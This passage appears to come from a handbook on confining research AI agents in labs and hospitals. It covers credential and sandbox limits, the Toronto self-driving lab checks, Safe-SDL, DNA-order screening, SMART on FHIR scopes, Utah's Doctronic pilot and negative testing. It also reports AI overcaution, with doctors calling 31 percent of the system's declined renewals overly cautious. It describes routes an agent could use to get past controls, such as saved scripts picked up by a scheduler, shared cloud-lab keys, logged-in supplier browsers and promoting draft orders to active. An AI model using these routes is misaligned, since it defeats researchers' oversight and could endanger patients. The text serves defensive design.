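Only the receiving service can stop all three attempts by itself, provided the scheduler can tell a scientist's sign-off from the agent's. If the scheduler can't, giving the agent its own account and running it in a closed sandbox together cover all three routes. Most universities have staff who can set up both, so a small group should probably start there before buying or writing special software for agents.

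Credential and network limits are better than the policy check at making forbidden actions impossible, but the policy check is still needed because it is the best place to limit the content of permitted actions. An account that may send email can send it to anyone the mail server allows, and a sandbox cannot count how many volunteers a row in a table represents.

Several limits are safer than one only if they can fail independently. If the harness builds its tool list from the same file that the policy check reads, one careless edit can make both too permissive. Limits can also fail together if the agent's code can change the sandbox settings, or if one administrator password controls the accounts, the gateway and the scheduler and somebody leaves it in a script. The group should keep the settings for each limit in a separate place and give none of the agent's accounts write access to them.

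## Keeping an agent from running experiments on its own

A group that wants to keep its agent from starting experiments has to decide how much access to give it to the equipment. There are five common levels of laboratory authority.

| Degree | What the agent does | What a person does | Does it satisfy a strict no-experiment rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse only | Interprets existing results | Plans and starts every experiment | Yes |
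| Draft a protocol | Writes a procedure | Reviews the procedure and starts it | Yes, if no person or program carries out an unreviewed draft |
| Simulate | Tries the procedure on a software model of the equipment | Decides whether to run it for real | Yes, if the simulator cannot reach the equipment |
| Submit with approval of each run | Sends a finished job towards the instrument | Approves or refuses each job | No |
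| Run within campaign limits | Chooses and submits jobs | Approves the limits once and can stop the series | No |

Submitting jobs breaks the strict rule even if a person approves each one, because only the approval step then stops the agent from starting a run. A group with a looser rule that only bars autonomous action could accept either approval of each run or campaign limits.

Simulators are often not fully separate from the laboratory. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a self-driving laboratory in Toronto, where software chooses experiments and automated equipment carries them out. One setting in the software replaces the instrument with a simulator and leaves the plans, files and records unchanged. This makes rehearsals realistic, but if somebody changes the setting, the same request starts a real run. A group with a strict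 rule against agents running experiments should run its simulator on a computer with no connection to the instrument.

The surest way to meet the strict rule is to leave no route from the agent to the equipment, which means no account on the scheduler, no network path to the instrument's computer and no access to folders that other software reads. This is more reliable than a check that refuses runs, because a check can let one through if its settings or information are wrong, and someone could turn on the agent's access by accident. But without a connection, a person has to transfer every job to the equipment. That would add little work at the Ginkgo experiment's pace, but it would defeat the purpose of a system such as AutoDNA.

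### The Toronto experiment

Liu and colleagues gave an agent a limited role in an experiment to find the best way to turn p-toluidine, a simple organic chemical, into a dye. The agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 5, proposed testing six oxidants at four strengths each, and chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in the wells of one plate.

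The agent's job was to decide which wells to measure and in what order, and to interpret the results. The measurements came from a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. Each measurement used one injection, normally 0.2 microlitres of a sample.

The system has three layers. Researchers and the agent share an online project room, where the researchers can see every tool call. The agent itself is the middle layer, and it can only propose actions that affect the instrument. Below it, laboratory services validate the proposals and carry them out. A proposal goes through four checks in turn:

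1. The agent's own process compares the request with the campaign limits and the approved method, and confirms that nobody has switched off execution or pressed the emergency stop.
2. The record-keeping service confirms that the sample exists and that the user has access to its project, then creates a record of the measurement before the job joins the queue.
3. A service on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument and checks the method against an approved list, the length of the queue and the state of the machine.
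4. Software polls the instrument straight after submission to catch a run that failed to start. The instrument's safety interlocks stay under the laboratory's control.

In Liu and colleagues' description, only the first check compares a request with the campaign's budget and list of wells, and that check runs on the same server as the agent. If it failed, the instrument's computer might accept an injection beyond the limit, as long as the method was on that computer's list. A laboratory that copies the design should repeat the budget check on the instrument's computer.

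Researchers have four controls. They approve each campaign once, on a card that shows the objective, wells, method and maximum number of injections. The agent drafts this card from the researcher's instructions, so the researcher has to check that it matches what they asked for. Researchers must also switch on agent execution, and can switch it off at any time. A Stop control cancels the agent's current turn. The emergency stop blocks all new submissions until a person releases it.

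Neither stop interrupts an injection already under way. This hardly matters for a seven-minute measurement, but a scientist who sees a button labelled "E-STOP" may expect it to halt the machine. Equipment that could injure someone needs a separate button that halts the machine.

### What the checks refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room during the physical campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

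| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent's process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent's process |
| Another session had claimed the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 | Agent's process |
| The queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

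Only one of these refusals stopped the agent from starting a run before a person had allowed it. Two others also concerned the agent's authority, because starting an existing campaign again could have created a second set of limits for the same experiment. The other nine mostly coordinated use of the instrument, which is necessary for any shared instrument, whether its users are people or agents. No request used an unapproved method or exceeded the budget, so the campaign did not test the checks on methods and budget.

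All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. If each run had needed approval, somebody would have had to answer 13 requests during that time. This is the main practical argument for campaign limits.

The agent's instructions tell it to treat a refusal as information and correct its request. This is good advice when another session is using the instrument, and the agent resubmitted those wells, but it would be bad advice if the agent took "execution is switched off" as an obstacle to get around. In this case the agent rightly posted its request in the project room, where the researcher could review it. A laboratory should make the two kinds of refusal look different to the agent and tell it to stop after any refusal that concerns permission.

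### How the injection limit changed

In the most instructive failure, the researcher decided about 20 minutes after approving the campaign to have every well measured, and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The request was reasonable, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step.

The agent did not exceed its authority, and nobody seems to have meant any harm. The campaign finished at exactly 20 injections, so it would have stayed within the original limit. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could change the limits outside the approval workflow, so the software may enforce a different limit from the one on the approved card. The remedy is to build an amendment step, because people will otherwise edit the record whenever an experiment changes. The instrument's computer could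 also block any campaign whose limits no longer match the approved version.

The limit of 20 also excluded the 11 single injections the agent had submitted before the researcher approved the campaign, as well as a blank run during method development. Repeated injections of 0.2 microlitres did little harm here, but they could use up a scarce sample. A limit set per sample instead of per campaign would cover injections submitted by any route.

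Nobody used the emergency stop or the Stop control during the campaign. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the system would pause by itself when something undesirable happened, wait for a person's decision, and then resume or abort. The evidence for the human controls is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the automatic ones.

### Does a tight budget make the agent less useful?

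The agent identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant by a wide margin, and an independent analysis of the same measurements agreed. Because the researcher had asked it to measure every well, the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent could choose measurements effectively. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the stored results through a simulated instrument. In 23 simulated campaigns with different budgets, the agent found the best well in every campaign that allowed at least eight injections. It typically reached that well at about the seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 on average.

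With a budget of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st injection. This was a single campaign, so the result may be due to chance. If it holds up, a generous limit can change how the agent searches and so isn't harmless. The comparison with random order is also weak, because Liu and colleagues did not test simple fixed schedules or standard statistical optimisation, either of which might have done as well without a language model.

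### What carries over to biology

The experiment was in chemistry and used one kind of reaction, one instrument and one plate, but its basic arrangement should transfer to much routine biological measurement. A plate reader or sequencer also has a queue, approved methods and a fixed set of samples, and a laboratory could limit an agent to those samples in the same way.

Starting a biological experiment is harder to contain than measuring finished samples. In Toronto, the reactions were over before the agent's campaign began, so a queue delay or a cancelled run changed little. Living cells keep growing while a job waits, and an emergency stop that leaves them without fresh medium may kill them. A biological campaign therefore needs both a way to stop and a plan for keeping the cells safe afterwards, such as moving them to an incubator or calling a technician.

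The Toronto checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether the experiment is hazardous. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical safety assessment before approval. In biology, somebody would also have to confirm that the strain, the DNA and the procedure match what the institution's biosafety committee approved. Software can easily match a well number against a list, but a match does not prove that the well contains the right organism.

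### Keeping a permitted run within safe conditions

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, deals with the physical conditions of a run. It starts from a permitted operating region, the set of laboratory conditions that the designers consider safe. These conditions can include temperatures, pressures, robot positions and which materials may meet. For each limit, a function *h* gives the remaining margin in the current state *x*:

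permitted region = all states *x* in which *h₁(x)* ≥ 0, *h₂(x)* ≥ 0, and so on for every limit

A state is inside the region only if it satisfies all the limits at once. If an incubator is at a safe temperature but a robot arm is in the way of its closing door, the state is still outside the region.

*Safe-SDL* then treats each physical operation like a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no half-finished change. It calls the procedure CRUTD, after the first five steps:

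1. *Create*: the agent submits a request, and the system logs it with the agent's reasoning.
2. *Read*: the system reserves the equipment and records the sensor readings.
3. *Undergo*: a simulation works through the whole operation, including the conditions between start and finish.
4. *Test*: software compares the simulated conditions with the permitted region.
5. *Do*: the equipment carries out the operation, and the system aborts it if the readings differ too much from the prediction.
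6. *Confirm*: sensors verify the result, and the system releases the equipment.

Reserving the equipment prevents two agents from sending conflicting commands to one machine. The system simulates the whole operation because a reaction can begin and end at safe temperatures but overheat in between. In the framework's main example, an agent asks to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a rise to 300 °C, the system refuses, and the agent submits a new plan that adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

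The comparison with databases is limited because some biological steps cannot be undone. A failed step leads to an abort and, where appropriate, a rollback, but no software can refreeze a thawed vial of cells without harming them. The simulation may also be poor, since a model that accurately predicts the temperature of a metal block may be useless for predicting how a new cell line will respond to that temperature.

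### A worked example of the filter

While the equipment is running, a filter called a control barrier function checks each command against the remaining margin. If a command would shrink the margin faster than a fixed constant times the margin itself, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe command.

Suppose an incubator must not exceed 42 °C and is now at 40 °C. The margin is *h* = 42 − *x*, where *x* is the temperature, so 2 °C remain. With a rate constant of 0.5 per minute, the fastest permitted heating is:

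0.5 per minute × 2 °C = 1 °C per minute

If the agent asks for 3 °C per minute, the filter reduces this to 1, but it would let a request for 0.4 pass unchanged. The cap falls to 0.5 °C per minute at 41 °C and to 0.25 at 41.5 °C, so the incubator approaches 42 °C more and more slowly and, in theory, never exceeds it. If the agent keeps asking for 3, the incubator reaches about 41.8 °C after five minutes.

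This calculation assumes that the temperature responds immediately and that the sensor is accurate. A real heating block can keep warming its contents after the heater switches off. With this constant, the filter must also update at least every two minutes, even under ideal conditions. If it set the rate to 1 °C per minute and did not update for three minutes, the incubator would reach 43 °C. The constant is also a choice, and at 2 per minute the filter would have allowed the original request.

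The filter makes a permitted run safer, but it does not check whether the run is permitted. If the agent has no authority to use the incubator, it may not heat it at any rate, whether 1 °C per minute or 3. The policy check should therefore run before the filter and refuse unauthorised requests outright. An unsafe heating rate can be corrected to the nearest safe one, but there is no nearest permitted substitute for a bacterial strain that the biosafety committee has not approved.

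Even a safe correction can spoil an experiment. Some procedures need a rapid jump in temperature, and a correction that slows the rise could produce a result that looks valid but isn't comparable with earlier ones. The system should record every correction and, where the rate matters to the experiment, abort the run instead of correcting it.

*Safe-SDL* leaves room for permission rules, such as lists of allowed materials, and cites one existing system in which a person must approve a plan before it reaches the hardware. It also proposes giving a system more autonomy only after it has worked without incident, typically for hundreds of operations, and automatically reducing that autonomy after an incident. The automatic reduction is sensible, but hundreds of runs of one procedure without incident would be poor evidence that the system can safely run a different one.

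The mathematics behind the filter is well established in control theory, but there is little evidence for the framework as a whole. *Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst example as a documented intervention but reports no measurements from it, and leaves deployment results to future versions. For now, the paper is more useful for learning how to build such limits than for estimating how often they prevent accidents.

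### Experiments that start somewhere else

An agent with no connection to the group's own equipment can still cause an experiment through other people or software. In the heart muscle example, a scheduler picked up a saved script. Backup or synchronisation software can create another route by copying the agent's files into other folders.

An agent could also run experiments through a cloud laboratory, which carries them out for remote customers. *Safe-SDL* describes Emerald Cloud Lab as using authentication, encryption and validation of commands against authorised experiment definitions. These measures keep outsiders from issuing commands and exclude unauthorised kinds of experiment, but they do not necessarily show that a scientist in the customer's group approved a particular job. If the agent has the group's access key, its job may look the same as one from a scientist. A strict rule would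 deny the agent that key and have it save proposed jobs for a scientist to review and submit.

People can also carry out an agent's instructions without realising that nobody has approved them. When the Toronto agent found execution switched off, it posted its request for the researcher, who had the authority to decide. In a busy laboratory's group chat, a technician who had just come on shift could mistake the same message for an assignment. Besides having a scientist approve each protocol, the group should clearly label the agent's messages and keep its drafts out of the channel where technicians receive their work.

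### Whether DNA suppliers would stop an agent's order

DNA suppliers check orders, but these checks may not protect a laboratory from an agent that buys without permission. Jason Gammack, an executive at one supplier, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common industry protocol, but Gammack calls it "largely an honor system", because a company that skips the checks may win the order.

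The United States has begun to replace this system for publicly funded research. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, using software verified by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Full enforcement begins in October 2027.

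The duties NTI describes concern the sequence and the customer, and none depends on whether a person or an agent placed the order. Suppose the heart group's agent used the university's account to order a harmless stretch of a human heart gene. The sequence would match no pathogen, the university would be a legitimate customer, and the supplier would ship the DNA. The screening would have worked as intended, but the agent would have broken the group's rule against supplying experiments.

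Screening DNA orders is meant to address a different danger, that someone will make a pathogen or toxin, and it has gaps there too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warned that a buyer could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them together. No single supplier would see the whole design. An agent could do this by accident while looking for the cheapest way to fill a large order. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

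A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. Under the new policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though NTI notes an exception for limited offline use. 王 reports Gronvall's concern that the rule covers newly sold machines but not the many already in laboratories. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. A group that owns an older machine should keep it off the agent's network, as with any other instrument.

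The policy also leaves out privately funded buyers, though two bills in Congress could extend screening to them. One, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). California is considering similar requirements. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may also screen so that they can sell in the American market. Wider coverage would make the checks harder to avoid, but a supplier would still need a way to know who in the customer's laboratory had authorised the purchase.

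A laboratory can have the agent prepare a list of sequences and have a scientist with a separate purchasing account review the list and place the order. If the supplier allows it, the laboratory can also require a second person to confirm the order before production begins. It should also keep the agent away from any browser logged in to the supplier's site, because the agent could place an order there itself.

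Federal funding rules give universities another reason to do this. Violating the new policy can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and NTI reports that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. An agent told to find the fastest or cheapest supplier could choose one that isn't certified, and the university would be responsible for the purchase.

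## Keeping an agent out of patient care

A research agent with no access to robots or suppliers can still affect patients in three ways. It can write to a clinical system, such as a patient's medication list at a hospital. It can read data that identify patients and act on what it learns, for example by messaging one of them. It can also produce a result that somebody else uses in care. Permissions in the record system can prevent most of the first, and keeping names out of the research data prevents much of the second, but software has far less control over how people use the agent's results.

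### Reading, drafting and signing in a hospital record

Many hospital record systems exchange data in a format called FHIR, which divides a record into types such as Observation (test results and measurements) and MedicationRequest (prescriptions). SMART on FHIR is the permission system that goes with it. A program requests scopes, short codes that name a type of data and the operations allowed on it. The hospital's server then issues a token for the scopes it grants. In the current version, scopes use the letters c, r, u, d and s for create, read, update, delete and search.

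| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Read and search one patient's test results |
| `system/Observation.rs` | Do the same for every patient the server makes available, with no user present |
| `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | Create a prescription for one patient |
| `patient/MedicationRequest.u` | Change a prescription that already exists |

The older version of SMART has only "read" and "write" permissions, and "write" covers creating, changing and deleting. A hospital that still uses it cannot let a program add an entry without also letting it change existing ones.

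*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that many commercial tools request broad access during setup because this makes them easier to connect, and advises hospitals to negotiate the minimum access before they buy. The heart muscle group's decision is easier because its agent works on a coded copy of the data and needs no permissions in the live record.

A hospital that wants an agent to help with orders has to separate drafting from signing. A drafted order waits in the record, and pharmacists and nurses act on it only after a clinician signs it. In FHIR, the order's status field is "draft" before the signature and "active" afterwards. The create scope (c) permits orders with either status, so the server needs an extra rule that rejects any order from the agent's account unless its status is "draft". The hospital must also withhold the update scope, or the agent could create a draft and then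 change it to "active".

The handbook would have a clinician approve every order individually. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, likewise want agents to gather information and prepare work while clinicians make the final decisions, though they support this with illustrative scenarios rather than trials. A research-only restriction rules out even a draft, because a draft changes an identifiable patient's record and a busy doctor may sign it along with a dozen others.

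Scopes restrict only programs that connect through this interface, so they do not limit an agent working in a browser where the cardiologist has logged in. Many hospitals also have older connections that file laboratory results directly into the record. The group should ask the hospital's IT staff which of these the agent's computer could reach.

### How agents perform in a simulated record system

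MedAgentBench, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2025, tests agents in a simulated medical record system built on FHIR. Physicians wrote 300 tasks involving 100 realistic patient profiles. The agent had to find information in half of the tasks and take an action, such as recording a measurement or ordering a test, in the other half. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70 percent of the tasks. It completed 85 percent of the information tasks but only 54 percent of the action tasks.

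Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The benchmark's design would limit newer scores too, because every agent had permission to write and the benchmark reported no separate rate of unauthorised writes. An agent could score 100 percent and still write to records that its user had told it to leave alone. A hospital that wants to know whether an agent obeys its limits would need tasks that the agent should refuse.

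### Separating research data from patients

An agent that never learns who the participants are cannot contact them or look up their records. Under US privacy rules, hospitals can de-identify data by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and record numbers, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Doctors' notes are the hardest part to clean because a name or an unusual accident can appear in any sentence. Even after the data is cleaned, a participant's rare genetic variants may still identify them.

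A de-identified copy of the patient record should also sit in a separate research environment, a set of computers with no connection to the live record. The hospital copies data in, the agent works on them there, and results leave only after somebody has checked them. If a nightly job automatically returned the agent's risk scores to the hospital's database, the separation would still protect privacy but would not keep the agent out of patient care.

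The agent's language model often runs on an outside company's servers, in which case any data the agent loads into its prompt leaves the research environment. The group has to either decide which model services may receive the data or run a model on its own machines.

Biorouter, an agent application associated with the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), restricts which models a chat can use. Biorouter's *Getting started* divides models into private ones, which run on the user's own computer or through two UCSF services, and public ones. Once a chat has used a private model or a private data source, the application refuses to switch it to a public model. It also applies default deny to ordinary connections to Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. It treats them as public, even if the user has entered a UCSF address, because it cannot check where they send data.

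The user can still undo the protection by choosing "Make this chat public" or typing a command. This suits a researcher who opened a private chat by mistake and has nothing sensitive in it, but it leaves the decision to someone who may be in a hurry. A hospital could instead require approval from whoever is responsible for the data. Using a private model only keeps the data with that model, so an agent with write access to the record can still use one to change a patient's medication.

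### Labels, checks and confirmation

The heart group should check outputs for small groups and participant codes. It should also send anything about individuals to a shorter list of recipients, which leaves out the cardiologist who treats some of the volunteers.

Some results will spread further than the group intended, so each one needs a label that stays with it. The label should identify the finding as unconfirmed research, give the model, data and date that produced it, and warn against using it in care. A warning at the top of a report is lost as soon as a reader copies one row into an email, so the label should be a column in every table and part of the image in every figure. It is much more effective if other software reads it too. For example, a hospital could set its import program to reject any file with a research label.

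A rare finding that could help a participant still has to go to the lead investigator, be handled under the ethics board's plan and be confirmed by a CLIA-certified laboratory. After using its key to identify the participant, the hospital has to check whether that person agreed to receive such findings. Staff then have to take a fresh sample for the laboratory, because the original tube may have held someone else's blood, in which case retesting it would confirm the variant but give the diagnosis to the wrong person.

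Once a person has read a result, software cannot take it back, even by deleting the file. The reader can photograph the screen, phone a colleague, or remember the finding at the patient's next appointment. A doctor who believes a patient is in danger may feel obliged to act. The group can still limit how many people see individual findings and have them agree in advance how to handle one. It should also make confirmation fast, because a conscientious doctor has good reason to bypass an official route that takes four months.

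### Where Utah gave an AI clinical authority

Utah has deliberately done what a research-only restriction forbids. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that questions patients and renews their prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months, provided that it kept to a contract. The terms appear in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title:

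- The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a treatment plan.
- The drug must be on a fixed list of 192, with no controlled substances.
- Patients prove their identity and submit a photograph of the label or bottle. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription records.
- A doctor takes over if the records conflict or the case falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient or pharmacist asks.
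- Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.
- Doctronic logs every decision and reports to the state each month, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

Utah also set doctors' review to loosen in phases for Nolla Health, whose app began writing first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

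| Doctors' review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Of every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Of a monthly sample | 5–10 percent | At least 10 percent |

Seven months into the partnership, the Doctronic system was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves each prescription renewal. The published results therefore describe an AI that makes recommendations, although news reports have often said the system renews prescriptions without human oversight.

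Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. At least one of the two doctors approved renewal in 97 percent of the cases where the system recommended it. The system declined to renew in the remaining 28 percent of all cases and passed them to doctors, who considered 31 percent of those decisions overly cautious.

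Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the sample was small. The 97 percent figure is also generous, because a second opinion on rejected renewals can only raise the score. The 91 percent figure is more useful for judging the next phase. If doctors wanted more information on 9 percent of the recommended renewals, that is roughly 6 of every 100 requests. In the second phase, a doctor would raise those questions only after the prescription had reached the pharmacy. Many of them may be minor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, rated the known disagreements as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The state did not yet have robust evidence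 of benefit.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in April, saying it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed further conditions. Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, would be removed from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and a "yes" to any of them would send the request to a doctor. Even permission only to renew existing prescriptions was too broad, because the danger depends on the drug. HealthDay reports that the state eventually dropped two drugs.

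The memorandum also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, had reported that Doctronic carried malpractice insurance holding its AI to the same standard as a physician. That insurance would do little for an injured patient who had waived the right to claim, and the state proposed deleting the waiver. Anyone who grants an agent clinical authority should review the customer terms as carefully as the safety plan.

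### What exclusion costs

Keeping agents out of care can harm patients too. In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) argue that predicting kidney disease does not treat it. A prediction tool may add to clinicians' workload if they have to interpret each output, choose the next step and carry it out by hand. The paper is a conceptual roadmap and does not test whether agents would reduce that work.

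In its memorandum, Utah supports its case with estimates that about 125,000 US deaths a year are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also points out that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. Requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record would hold the AI to a higher standard than people.

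The number of deaths is a poor measure of what the pilot could achieve, since it includes people who forget their pills or stop because of side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, in which he included being unable to afford the drug. The comparison with pharmacists is also weaker than it looks. As the memorandum acknowledges, a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know the history, and long-term illness is where a missing record matters most.

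Doctors also learn things from a routine renewal that no form asks about. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash that may or may not come from the drug. Doctronic's system does ask about side effects, so the disagreement is about whether it can judge the answers. The first-phase results on that point are encouraging, but there are too few of them to settle the question.

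None of this justifies giving the heart group's agent access to patient records. Doctronic's system does one clinical task, with a fixed drug list and doctors on call, while the heart agent explores test results that no certified laboratory has confirmed. For study participants, the main drawback of keeping the agent out of patient care is the wait for a confirmed result, which the group can shorten by arranging the laboratory and the ethics plan before the agent finds anything. If the hospital later wants an agent in its cardiology clinic, it should set up a separate one, with its own account and clinical conditions, instead of widening the research agent's permissions.

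## Testing that the limits hold

Before a group relies on its limits, it has to check that the written rules mean what it intended, that the software applies them, and that the agent can't bypass the software. Evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, the heart muscle group could have an excellent policy that the harness never loads. Or its policy check could work, but the agent could still put a file in a shared folder from which a scheduler starts the robot.

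To test the rules, the group can write a few dozen example requests and have the lead investigator decide which should succeed before seeing how the policy treats them. A programmer then runs the requests through the policy engine alone, and any disagreement reveals a mistake in a rule or in somebody's understanding of it. To test the software, the programmer sends the same requests through the complete system and must also check the robot's queue, since a job could be waiting there despite a refusal message. To look for other routes, somebody uses the agent's own account and machine to try to reach each forbidden system without using the approved tool.

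Automated audits of software repositories check only wording. Such an audit scans a project's README, documentation and code, and may deduct points if a tool that handles clinical information lacks a statement that it is not for diagnosis. Because the audit does not run the program, a developer can raise the score by adding one sentence, without reducing the agent's access. The search of 163 skill files for explicit limits was also a check on wording.

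### Requests that the system should refuse

A negative test attempts a forbidden action and passes only if the system refuses it. The heart group needs at least one for each action on its banned list: robot runs, DNA orders, reading or writing patient records, and changes to the rules. It also needs one that tries to use a tool the policy doesn't list, to test default deny.

A short script should send these requests. If the group instead asks the agent to misbehave, the model may decline, leaving the policy check untested. The tester also has to find out why each request failed. A robot run that fails because the robot is switched off does not test the policy. Each negative test should therefore be paired with a similar, permitted request that should succeed. Otherwise, a system that refuses everything because its account has expired would pass every negative test.

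Mistakes in numerical limits tend to occur at the limit itself, where a programmer has written "less than" instead of "at most". The heart agent's policy needs tests on both sides of each number and with the number missing.

| Limit in the policy | Request to allow | Requests to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 variants per search | 5 variants | 6 variants; no number |
| At most 500 computing hours in total | 1 hour, with 499 already used | 1 hour, with 500 already used; −10 hours |
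| At least 10 people behind every result | 10 people | 9 people; no number |
| Nothing after 31 March 2027 | A request on 31 March | A request on 1 April; no date |

The policy as written would allow the request for −10 hours because it sets no lower limit. If the software that keeps the running total then subtracted 10 hours from it, the agent would gain 10 hours with each such request. The tester should also send two one-hour requests at the same moment when 499 hours have been used. If both checks read the total before either updates it, both requests will pass.

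Finding a fault with tests like these takes fewer resources than finding it during an experiment. A test plate with 21 microlitres in one well might have revealed the gap in Ginkgo's volume rule before the robots used any reagents.

### Breaking each layer on purpose

Overlapping limits can hide each other's faults. If the scheduler rejects the agent's account, a forbidden run will fail even when the policy check is broken, and the group will still believe it has two working limits. The group should therefore disable one limit at a time on a test copy of the system, repeat the negative tests, and note which remaining limit blocks each request.

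Layers can also fail by crashing. The tester can stop the policy check while the agent is working, cut its connection to the record of approvals, or make the participant counter return nothing. In each case, the harness should refuse the affected requests. If it continues when the policy check does not respond, the system allows everything during a crash, including actions the policy file forbids.

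To test revocation, the group withdraws the agent's access during a task and measures how long its requests keep succeeding. A one-hour token may keep working until it expires if the receiving service checks only the signature and expiry time. The group should also withdraw access while a job is queued, because the scheduler may still run it.

The tester should try the emergency stop with an empty queue, with jobs waiting and with a run in progress. The tester should also restart the server while the stop is on, to check that restarting doesn't release it. Ordinary work may never trigger the stop, and it didn't in Liu and colleagues' campaign.

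Simulated instruments and synthetic patient records make it safe for a test to fail. A simulator logs any command that reaches it, without putting real samples at risk. Testers can give the synthetic patients unusual surnames, then search every report, email and log for those names to see where the data went. A simulator will not reproduce every fault of the real machine, such as a queue that is slow to cancel, so the group should repeat the most important tests on the real instrument, using water instead of samples.

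Laboratories have no established score for this kind of testing. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes L3-Bench, a protocol that would grade whole experiments on safety violations, recovery from faults and physical results. The protocol has not yet been validated on hardware.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can cover every possible request, while a test tries only a limited number. Software translates the policy into logic. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical statement true, then searches for a request that the policy allows but the group wanted to forbid. If no such request exists, the group has proof that the policy forbids everything they wanted it to.

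Suppose the heart group wants to verify that the agent can never save or send results on fewer than ten people. It states the property like this:

for every request: if the policy allows it, and the action is `save_report`, `save_protocol` or `send_email`, then the smallest group has at least 10 people

The heart agent's policy fails because the solver would find a request to save a draft protocol in the project area where the smallest group has one person. The permission covers reports, protocols and emails, but the ten-person prohibition applies only to reports and emails, so the agent could write a result about participant 417 into a draft protocol. A tester who thought of protocols as lists of pipetting steps could easily have missed this.

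Adding `save_protocol` to the prohibition would close the gap, but it would also block every protocol that contains no results, because those files have no group size to report. The counting software would first need a way to mark them.

Even after that repair, the proof would depend on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The software that counts participants gets the number right.
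- Every request passes through the policy check.
- The check has loaded the version of the policy that the group verified.
- The group stated the right property. A proof about tables with ten participants does not cover a sentence about one of them.

AWS's proofs about the Cedar engine do not remove these assumptions.

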